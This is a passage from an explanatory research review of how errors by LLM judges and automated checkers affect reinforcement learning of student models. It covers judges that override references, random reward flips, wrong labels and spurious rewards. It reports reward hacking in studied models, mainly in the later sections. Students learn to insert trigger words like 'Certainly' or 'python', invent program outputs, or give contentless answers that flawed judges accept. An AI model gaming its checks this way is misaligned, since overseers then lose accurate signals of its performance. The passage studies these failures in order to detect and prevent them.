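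Two other results suggest that gaps grow with the strength of the judge's belief. Gaps were larger when the false reference named a famous person than an obscure one, presumably because the judge has firmer knowledge of what famous people did and did not do. On FreshQA, gaps were larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly.

This helps to reconcile the experiment with the results of Krumdick and colleagues, whose judges followed human references well on exactly the questions they could not answer. Those references were true, and the judges probably had no firm view. The swapped references were false, and the judges had good reason to be sure of that. For training, the most worrying case is a true reference that contradicts a firm but false belief, and neither experiment isolates it. (A later case, in which a student trains under a judge that sees the reference, comes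 closer.)

### What prompting can do

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. The figures are accuracy gaps on SciQ, in percentage points.

| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Explicit order to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, majority of several runs | 65.4 | 11.8 |

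The explicit instruction helped on all four datasets but left most of the gap in place. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap for plausible swaps on all four, but widened it for random swaps on every dataset except PopQA. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge had explicitly used its own knowledge to contradict the reference. In the Mowgli case, GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the answer repeated the error, and that the right answer was Shere Khan.

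Reasoning hurt GPT-4o in many cases, while the thinking version of Qwen-3-30B did much better than the ordinary one. These results don't necessarily conflict, because developers train the thinking versions separately, and that training may teach a model to follow its instructions while it reasons. A prompt that merely asks for reasoning gives the judge more opportunity to reason against the reference. Comparing the two Qwen versions cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of the extra training.

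### Is it sensible to resist a false reference?

One could object that the judges behaved well. If a reference lists the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy, the data is wrong, and a careful human marker would also hesitate. Lee and colleagues reply that a judge's task is to follow its instructions and grade against the reference, whatever it believes. That standard is fair for testing obedience, but a developer training a student model wants to reward true answers, and a judge that catches errors in the references would give better rewards.

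The objection has some support in the data, because judges were less likely to follow absurd references than believable ones. But it does not justify GPT-4o's verdicts. A sensible judge that noticed a wrong reference would accept the true answer, and GPT-4o did so only 14.5% of the time on SciQ. Its J was also about zero when measured against the truth. Qwen-2.5-72B behaved more sensibly, but it still accepted nearly half of the false answers when they matched the reference.

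A judge should overrule a reference only if the judge is more often right when the two disagree. On the finance questions, experts had written and verified the references, while GPT-4o answered 68% of the questions correctly, so it should nearly always have followed the references. On the MT-Bench questions, however, more than a third of the original references had a wrong answer or bad reasoning, and GPT-4o answered 75% of the questions correctly. A judge that overruled those references when it disagreed might well have improved the grades.

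Changed facts are another common source of conflict. A reference newer than the judge's training data may correctly name a champion or head of government who differs from the one the judge learned. The small gaps for fast-changing facts on FreshQA are somewhat reassuring, since they suggest that judges readily follow the reference on such facts. Facts that were stable for decades and then changed are probably a bigger problem. Sometimes the dataset is older than the judge, and the references are out of date instead.

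When a judge disagrees with the reference answer, the judge's own assessment cannot show which of the two is wrong. It therefore seems safer to have the judge grade by the reference and report the disagreement separately, so that a person can check those questions before training.

### References that are true but incomplete

Even a judge that follows the reference will reject correct answers that the reference omits. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied this for short factual answers in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. In their development data, a judge given only the list of accepted answers made 66 false rejections and 5 false acceptances in 624 verdicts. The false rejections occurred mostly where the list was incomplete.

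They then took 998 new answers from a public collection and had people research the facts behind 400 of them. They estimate that about 30% of the answers marked wrong in the collection for not matching the reference are factually correct, while only about 4% of those marked right are factually wrong. A match with the reference is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

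The proposed remedy, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches the reference unless it contains a serious factual error. Otherwise it consults a short note of facts from Wikipedia. A model prepares this note from the question alone so that the student's answer cannot influence it. The best reference-only judge had average errors of about 3% on wrong answers and 20% on right ones. FactForm's were about 7% and 8%, raising J from about 0.78 to 0.85. FactForm costs roughly four times as much per answer and did worse than the simple judge on answers that already matched the reference, so it is worth using mainly when the references have gaps.

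Long answers have a similar problem. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people considered right and accepted only 3% of those they considered wrong, for a J of about 0.82. Some of the wrongly rejected answers were accurate but less specific than the judge required. A student trained on these verdicts would probably learn to give more detail, which might be desirable in law but would not necessarily make its answers right more often.

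### Correct, missing and wrong references by subject

The experiments so far mostly concern short facts and finance. In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) compared references in mathematics, science and coding. They were checking a training method in which a judge compares the student's reasoning with a worked solution that the student never sees. They kept the student's answers fixed and gave the judge the correct solution, no solution, or the solution to a different problem. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and 4 or 5 counted as acceptance.

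The researchers report the average of the false positive and false negative rates. J is 1 minus twice that average, which gives the following values for a judge with 4 billion parameters:

| Subject | Correct reference | No reference | Reference from another problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Science, multiple choice | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Science, open-ended | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
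| Coding | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

In mathematics, giving the judge the correct reference nearly tripled J. A larger judge did not make up for a missing reference, since a 14-billion-parameter model reached only 0.23 without one and 0.64 with one. But the judge does need to be above some minimum size, because a 0.6-billion-parameter judge stayed close to 0 in mathematics whatever reference it had.

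The wrong reference did not produce the resistance that Lee and colleagues observed. The prompt asked how likely the student's reasoning was to lead to the reference solution. If that solution belonged to another problem, a judge that followed the prompt would reject every answer, and its J would be exactly 0. The result in mathematics was close to this. Random verdicts would also give a J of 0, so the result does not prove that the judge followed the prompt. Still, a small model is seldom confident of the answer to a hard mathematics problem, so it would have little reason to override the reference.

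In coding, the reference made almost no difference, and even a wrong one did little harm. Xiang and colleagues explain that the judge can trace the program on the problem's example inputs to check whether it produces the required outputs. In mathematics and science, a judge without a reference often has to solve the problem itself to know whether the final answer is right. A reference program is also less useful for comparison than a reference number, because two correct programs can look entirely different.

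The coding result comes from one judge and one set of problems, and longer programs would be harder to trace. Running the programs also still gives better training feedback than having the judge read them. A student trained on rewards from test runs solved 55% of a separate set of coding problems at the first attempt, compared with 42% for one trained on the judge's scores.

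## Rewards that are wrong at random

A judge that makes many mistakes can still train a student well if its errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. Over thousands of verdicts, such errors largely cancel out, leaving the judge's tendency to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. This is the best argument that an imperfect judge is good enough. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) showed this effect mathematically for GRPO in *Rate or Fate?*.

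### How random errors change a training step

Let *p* be the share of the student's answers to a question that are wrong. A right answer earns an average reward of 1 − FNR, and a wrong one earns FPR on average. The difference between the two is J. The average reward over all the answers is

$$m = (1 - \mathrm{FNR}) - J p$$

and because every reward is either 0 or 1, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{m(1 - m)}$$

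GRPO's subtraction of the average leaves the distance between right and wrong answers unchanged, and its division by *σ* rescales that distance. On average, then, the advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by

$$\text{gap} = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

The gap determines how strongly a training step favours right answers. In the simplest version of the model, the share of wrong answers then changes at the rate

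$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, [p(1-p)]^2$$

where *t* is training time and *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. There are two reasons for the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which is why it is squared. The student learns from the contrast between right and wrong answers, and there is little contrast when nearly all of them are of one kind. The same push also moves a probability less when it is already close to 0 or 1.

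Apart from J, every quantity after the minus sign is positive, so the sign of J determines whether *p* rises or falls. If J is positive, *p* falls towards 0 and the student learns. If J is 0, the equation predicts no change, and any drift in accuracy is due to chance. If J is negative, *p* rises towards 1, and more training makes the student worse. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors with a positive J change how fast the student learns but not the final outcome. The exception, even with a perfect judge, is a student that never gets a question right, which learns nothing from that question because it has no right answers to reinforce.

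### A judge with a J of 0.3

The judge in the earlier example accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and its student is wrong 80% of the time. The average reward is 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66, which makes *σ* about 0.47 and the gap about 0.63. With a perfect judge, the average reward would be 0.2, *σ* would be 0.4 and the gap would be 2.5. Learning therefore starts at about a quarter of the speed it would have with a perfect judge.

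The delay grows as the student approaches perfection. According to the equation, reducing the share of wrong answers from 80% to 10% takes about 3.2 times as long as with a perfect judge, and reducing it to 1% takes about 5.5 times as long. This happens because *σ* keeps shrinking with a perfect judge, whereas a judge that still rejects 10% of right answers keeps *σ* from shrinking below 0.3. Late in training, the share of wrong answers falls in proportion to 1/*t* with such a judge and 1/*t*² with a perfect one.

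A student can also learn at different speeds from two judges with the same J. Suppose the student is right 13% of the time. A strict judge that accepts no wrong answers but rejects 70% of right ones has a J of 0.3, and so does a lenient judge that accepts every right answer and 70% of wrong ones. The gap is about 1.55 for the strict judge and 0.68 for the lenient one, against 2.97 for a perfect judge. An accepted answer stands out from its group much more under the strict judge, which accepts about one answer in 25, than under the lenient judge, which accepts about three in four. For a student that is right 87% of the time, the two judges' gaps swap, and the student learns faster from the lenient judge.

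### Experiments with random flips

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs for 10,239 problems. They ran tests to check whether each program was right, then changed some verdicts at random to produce the error rates they wanted. They trained five models per setting for 1,410 steps and measured how many of 594 separate problems the models solved on the first attempt. The untrained model solved about 12.8%.

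| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J had the predicted effect. At a J of 0.3, the strict judge produced 40% of the improvement from clean rewards and the lenient judge 23%. The gaps calculated above imply starting speeds of 52% and 23%, so the simple model does fairly well. Rad and colleagues connect the difference between the two judges to the late stage of training, but their equation predicts an advantage for the lenient judge at that stage, because false rejections slow the final approach. The gap at the start is a better explanation, since the students still failed about five problems in six when training ended. The experiment therefore supports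 the claim about speed but cannot show that noisy and clean training reach the same final performance.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) examines both how common errors are and how they are distributed. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, using the share of tests passed as the reward. In the main experiment, they reversed the test results for a whole group of 16 answers at once, with a probability between 5% and 50%. Late in training, models trained with clean rewards averaged 0.890 on 90 separate problems. Compared with those models, the loss was less than 1 point at reversal rates up to 20% and about 2 points at 30%. Peak scores fell by 8 points at 40% and by 30 points at 50%. With so few problems and only three to six runs per setting, the true loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points.

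Reversing the rewards of single answers did more damage than reversing those of whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 for clean rewards. When a whole group is reversed, every advantage in it changes sign, so one step in ten pushes in exactly the wrong direction while the rest remain correct. Reversing single answers can also create differences in reward where there were none. If all 16 answers are right and one gets a score of 0 by mistake, its advantage is about −3.9, and training pushes the student away from a correct solution. Real checkers probably fall between the two cases. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on answers to the same question, though the question's difficulty may explain part of it.

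Plesner and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of false rejection and false acceptance rates, each between 5% and 50%. The best score was at least 0.86 in 21 of them and lowest, at 0.78, when both rates were 50%. These results cannot show which error is worse because of how the errors were introduced. For each group of answers, one random draw decided whether all passes became failures, and another decided whether all failures became passes. If only one of these happened, every answer in the group got the same test score, so the student learned nothing from the tests. If both happened, the results were reversed. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the probabilities of these outcomes, so any difference between a combination and its swapped version comes from chance, and each combination had only one random seed. The evidence that false acceptances do more harm at equal J therefore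 comes from Rad and colleagues.

The most striking tolerance of errors was in mathematics. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, giving a J of 0.2. They used PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when the rewards were correct. When the rewards on 50% of questions were reversed, giving a J of 0, the model didn't learn. Some of the improvement is probably in formatting, because a starting score as low as 4.82% suggests that the untrained model often failed to give its answer in the expected form.

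### When slower learning becomes a loss

In the same experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that value.

One possible reason is that the equation describes the average step. Each actual step uses a limited number of answers, so by chance it also reinforces features unrelated to correctness. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps this random push about equally strong however good the judge is. With the judge in the worked example, the useful push is only a quarter as strong as with a perfect judge, so it would take about sixteen times as many answers to make the random push equally small by comparison. A student that is sensitive to the random push may collapse before the useful push adds up. This is a guess about Llama, but it would explain why models with the same J can have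 such different outcomes.

If the number of training steps is fixed, a judge that slows learning produces a worse model, even if unlimited training would have closed the gap. Rad and colleagues also show that when training penalizes drift from the starting model, as the original GRPO does, it settles where the rewards and the penalty balance. A lower J moves that point closer to the starting model, and more steps don't help once training reaches it. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues with a fixed number of passes, a drift penalty and no cap on the size of a step. Random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and setting. In a short test, restoring the cap recovered about 6 points.

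### Wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes

In all of these experiments the errors came from a random number generator. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the test runs with LLM judges that read the code and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the student's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 from real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined to 0.652, while the judge's own scores kept rising. Both judges recognised over 90% of passing results, but the smaller one accepted more failures. The comparison has one run per judge and doesn't reveal how the student gained the extra reward. (Errors that a student learns to trigger are the subject of the next section.)

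Errors can do lasting harm even when the student cannot exploit them. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an answer key made of the model's own wrong answers, and its accuracy on MATH-500 came within 5% of the result with a correct key. This suggested that the key hardly mattered, but Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that many of the supposedly wrong answers were right, because the original key was incomplete or the checker was too literal. To find these, they had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to each problem, used a program and a GPT-5 judge to look for matches, and inspected samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

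A student trained on the remaining labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct labels, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a student rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, so any gain over the untrained model probably came from formatting. When the students had several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model, by up to 6.1 points. Any share of wrong labels lowered scores, and larger shares lowered them more. The average loss rose from 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

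These results don't contradict the experiments with random flips, because the equation applies to each question separately. Suppose a student answers a question correctly 20% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time and gives other wrong answers 30% of the time. If the answer key lists that common wrong answer as correct, the checker rejects every right answer and accepts 50 of every 80 wrong ones. J is then about −0.6 on that question, and it stays negative each time the question comes up. The average J over a dataset can therefore be well above zero while the student unlearns a tenth of the questions. When flips are random each time a question comes up, J is positive on every question as long as fewer than half of the verdicts are flipped.

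The wrong labels were also unusually easy to learn. Training rewards were 149% higher than with correct labels, because the student already tended to give those wrong answers. Its outputs became less varied sooner, so it was less likely to produce the right answer. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. With 50% of labels wrong, five modified training methods gave no consistent improvement over GRPO, including a correction formula given the true error rates.

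Human errors can have a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected errors in 62% of them. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

An LLM judge's errors are likely to be more like these labels than like coin flips. A judge that has learned a common misconception accepts it every time, and a student trained on similar text probably produces it often. J is negative on such a question, even if its average on other questions is high. An audit that measures only overall J can therefore miss the questions on which training does harm, so it is worth calculating J by topic or, with enough answers, by question.

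### Random rewards that raised test scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, regardless of its answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of 0, so the equation predicts no systematic improvement. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

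Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to the cap on how much one training step can change the student. Suppose the cap allows a token's probability to rise by at most 20% of its current value. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08, because probabilities cannot exceed 1, but a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches its limit at 0.012. The cap therefore restricts increases for rare tokens more than for common ones, so random rewards strengthen what the model already tends to write. For Qwen2.5-Math, this included reasoning in the style of computer code, which the researchers think helped it solve problems.

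A rival explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems, and training on random rewards helps it retrieve memorised answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On new problems that no model could have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable improvements.

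Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that the cap has too small an effect to explain the gains. They found that the cap makes the model's outputs more predictable, but that this alone is not enough to improve them. They attribute the gains to the model's strength, because a strong model writes fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce by accident. They also report gains outside the Qwen family. They acknowledge that Qwen2.5-Math may have seen test material, but believe that their own training data does not overlap with the model's.

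A newer experiment raises problems for all three explanations. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and two versions of OLMo 2. The earlier version came from the end of general training, and the later one from shortly afterwards, when the developers had moved on to more selective data. Both versions trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the earlier version had written the answers, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. When the later version had written them, it gained 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9. Accidental rewards for wrong answers cannot account for the difference between the versions, because both received the same ones. Memorised test problems are also an unlikely cause, because the problems were new.

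Mao and colleagues suggest that random training can bring out skills a model has but does not reliably use. In another test, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The instruction was apparently enough for some runs to improve without real questions.

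But the improvement was unreliable. Across twelve later versions of OLMo 2, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three. The highest scores are also a poor guide to what random rewards can do alone, because picking the best of 32 runs by test accuracy uses ground truth. The cause of the original Qwen result is still unsettled, and several of the explanations may be partly right.

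The dispute matters for judges because a higher test score doesn't prove that their feedback helped. If a developer trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an LLM judge and its MATH-500 score rises by 20 points, the judge's verdicts may have contributed nothing. This is more likely when the starting score is low, because training can appear to improve reasoning when it only makes up for a bad prompt. Shao and colleagues' follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes a meaningless prompt that improved the same model's result by 19.4% over its default prompt without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies.

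A convincing report of useful feedback therefore needs a comparison with random rewards, and preferably a second model family and a test newer than the models. Few models outside the Qwen family have been tested. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a student, and 44 of them used a Qwen model. The experiments with random flips also relied mostly on Qwen, but they include the comparison with random rewards. With a J of 0, Rad and colleagues' student gained only 0.6 points and Lv and colleagues' student did not learn, so the larger gains at positive J came from the verdicts. Plesner and colleagues' student improved from 0.49 to a peak of 0.60 even with half of the groups reversed. It was still penalized for leaving out the code block, so about a quarter of the gain from clean training may have had nothing to do with the test results.

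## Wrong acceptances that the student learns to trigger

Zhu and Kang's wrong labels each rewarded a specific wrong answer to one question. A judge can also have a flaw that lets the student get reward on any question, as with the earlier hypothetical judge that accepted every answer containing a certain phrase.

### One wrong rule at a time

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such flaws into an otherwise perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right result, so the researchers knew the true reward for every answer. They trained two students, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo 3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, and gave the checker a different error in each run. The table shows how often the trained students answered correctly on the first attempt, tested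 on 500 new questions.

| The checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo 3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
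| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues call the three outcomes delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and false rejections mostly caused delay, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when the checker randomly rejected half of its right answers. False rejections that follow a pattern do little harm if the student has another way to give the right answer. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that misled the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic.

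False acceptances that follow a pattern were much worse. When the checker tolerated errors of up to 10%, it was accepting nearly every answer by about step 50. Answers in the same group then received the same reward, so learning stopped and accuracy plateaued. Accuracy also plateaued under the "Certainly" rule. Some of the remaining improvement over the untrained model may not reflect new skill, since sampling the untrained Qwen model less randomly alone raised its score from 20.6% to 53.3%.

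With the "python" rule, accuracy collapsed even though J was never negative. This checker never rejected a right answer, so J was 1 − FPR, which cannot be less than 0. J also started high, because the students rarely triggered the rule at first. The equation for random errors would predict slower learning or, at worst, none. It fails here because it treats all wrong answers alike, whereas this checker gave wrong answers containing "python" the same reward as right answers.

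### Why one word was worse than another

Under the "Certainly" rule, the student began its answer with the word and then worked through the sum, usually correctly. Under the "python" rule, it wrote a short program and made up the output, because it could not run the program. For the sum above, it gave −033.054 instead of 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues found that two quantities, both measured before training, largely determined the damage. One is how often the student already produces the trigger. The other, which they call conditional advantage, is the average true advantage of the answers that contain it:

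$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

Here *S*<sub>t</sub> is the set of answers containing trigger *t*, and *A*\* is an answer's advantage according to a perfect checker. Conditional advantage therefore measures whether answers with the trigger tend to be better or worse than the student's other answers, not how much extra reward the flawed checker gives them.

To test these quantities, the researchers collected three-word phrases that the untrained OLMo model used in 5% to 15% of its answers. They trained about 60 students, each with a different phrase as the trigger. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

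| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

A frequent phrase that tended to accompany wrong answers (a negative conditional advantage) led to collapse. The student with "reason step by" as its trigger ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering. Phrases that tended to accompany right answers spread during training and produced a plateau, whether they were initially frequent or rare. Rare phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers mostly disappeared before the flawed rule could reinforce them, and those students did nearly as well as with a perfect checker. The experiment ran each phrase only once and covered a narrow range of frequencies, so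 it does not establish how rare a trigger has to be to be safe.

Because both quantities depend on the student, the same flaw can harm one model but not another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that rule had no effect on it. Accepting approximate answers had only stalled the other two students, but it made this one collapse at most of the tolerance levels. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this model could already get close to the right number, so rewarding near misses provided little signal for improvement.

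A checker with a lower error rate can also do more harm. When the researchers halved the range of accepted errors, so that the checker accepted only overestimates or only underestimates, it made fewer false acceptances at the start. But the students, especially OLMo, did worse than with the full range, probably because the one-sided reward pushed them steadily in one direction.

The three outcomes reappeared with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The remaining doubt is whether the setup is realistic, since the task is simple and the researchers chose the flaws.

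### Weakening the rule and adding a perfect checker

The "python" rule lost most of its effect when it applied only some of the time. When it accepted 80% of the wrong answers containing "python", training was much slower but did not collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, began to recover after about step 100 and settled below the level reached with a perfect checker. At 50%, the students no longer exploited the rule and did almost as well as with that checker.

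Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity uses true rewards, so it does not depend on how often the rule fires. A better explanation is that even once every answer contains the trigger, the student still gains from being right unless the rule always fires. If it always fires, right and wrong answers earn the same reward and J is 0. If it fires 80% of the time, J is 0.2, and at 50% the student gains considerably more from being right.

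Checking a random 20% of answers would have the same effect as a rule that fires 80% of the time. Egashira and colleagues instead replaced the flawed checker with a perfect one for whole training steps. Doing this every tenth step was enough to turn the plateaus into delays. Under the "python" rule, accuracy still collapsed, but more slowly, and preventing the collapse took a perfect checker every second step.

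Even then, the students usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, so both checkers accepted their answers. Because the flawed checker then accepted every answer, it gave no training signal, and all further learning came from the steps that used the perfect checker.

The flawed checker's rewards cannot reveal this problem. In the small simulations of *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), acceptance kept rising while correctness eventually fell, and the same training rewards could occur with quite different levels of correctness. Audits supplied the missing information, and exploitation became less likely as the audits covered more of the wrongly accepted answers.

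### Judges that see the right answer

Real LLM judges have exploitable flaws too, even when they see a reference answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) found that many judges of mathematical answers sometimes accepted empty or contentless responses. Larger judges did so less often on average, but size alone did not prevent this.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based checker and a judge that reconsidered the answers the rules had rejected. A 1.5-billion-parameter judge with no special training raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 55.0 with the rules alone to 57.3. The researchers then trained this judge to grade more accurately. On a fixed set of difficult cases, the share of right answers it accepted rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its accepted answers that were right rose from 68% to 73%.

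Training with the more accurate judge gave worse results. Around step 450, the training reward jumped as the student began giving contentless responses that the judge accepted. The true reward fell and training collapsed. Huang and colleagues estimated the true reward from the verdicts of GPT-4o, which was also given the reference and agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers. In another run, they used a judge that gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. This is encouraging, but one run with one student does not show that such judges are safe in general.

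Gupta and Joshi describe a similar case in which students collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly into empty outputs. Training the judge further on responses it had wrongly accepted prevented these collapses. A fresh search still found other responses that the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

The judge without special training also accepted contentless responses when Huang and colleagues tested it directly, yet their student never exploited this. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) offer an explanation based on how often students produce such responses before training. For each kind of contentless response, they multiplied that frequency by how often the judge accepted it. Students exploited a flaw in 12 of 36 runs, and in all 12 they first exploited the kind with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first kind exploited in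 only 6 of those runs.

All of this exploitation happened on hard questions, where an accepted contentless response is often the only accepted answer in its group and so gets a large advantage. On easy questions, many correct answers in the group are also accepted, and the contentless response's advantage was only about 40% as large.

However, Lyu and colleagues had to teach the student to give contentless responses before the main training. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter student gave only 19 such responses in 174,760 attempts, and without this preparation it exploited no flaw within 300 steps. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which flaw a student will find first, but it provides little evidence about how often students find one unaided. With longer training or a more capable student, even a response that is rare at first could well be exploited.

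### Leaky unit tests

Wrong acceptances do not always lead to plateaus or collapse. Unit tests for programs also accept some wrong answers, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how this affects training. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main analysis before seeing the results.

The training problems came from MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. An extended version adds about 105 tests per task. Before training, about 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B five times with each set of tests, for 400 steps. All the students were then graded with the extra tests on 292 separate problems.

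Training rewards were 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the stricter ones. On the separate problems, the students trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher. The upper confidence bound on this difference was 0.75 points, below the limit of 1.5 that Zhang had set in advance. Small DeepSeek and Llama models also stayed within the limit.

Some of the excess reward went to programs with real bugs. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs in the main experiment that had earned a reward but failed the extra tests, and judged 48% of them to be wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faults in the extra tests. But the students did not learn to produce more wrong programs. The wrong programs' share of the rewards did not grow over 400 steps, or over 800 in a follow-up with the DeepSeek and Llama models, though a modest increase could have gone undetected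 in the Llama runs. Untrained models already wrote programs with most of the same wrong outputs, so the tests seem to have rewarded mistakes the models already made, without leading them to make new ones.

A likely reason is that each gap in the tests is specific to one task. "Certainly" works on every arithmetic question, but an incorrect program that passes three weak tests on one task is useless on the next. The errors are still systematic by the definition used here, but the student cannot learn a general habit from them.

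The 0.20-point result is less reassuring than it looks, because training improved the students by only about 2 points on the separate problems, and a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain. The models were also small and the programs were short. The safest conclusion is that leaky tests make training rewards a poor measure of progress, even when the tests do no visible harm to the student.

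### Does structure matter more than rate?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of a judge's errors matters more than their rate, and that harm depends especially on whether the student can find and reproduce an error. They call the evidence strong in a narrow set of settings and thin elsewhere. Most of the tasks are mathematical, few of the trained models exceed 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from a single random seed or a single pairing of student and judge.

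The heavy reliance on Qwen models could also bias the conclusion. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, six models first learned from examples, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Only two, both Qwen models, went on to hack their rewards in training. Llama-3.1-8B hacked them rarely or not at all. Studies of Qwen may therefore overstate how readily other students exploit a flawed judge. However, the OLMo results show that plateaus and collapse also occur in non-Qwen models.

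A newer experiment supports part of the conclusion. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to name which of ten features, such as the user's role, had decided whether a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. A program could work out the true answer exactly, so they could compare several faulty graders with a perfect one. The true reward was 0.731 before training and averaged 0.871 after training with the perfect grader.

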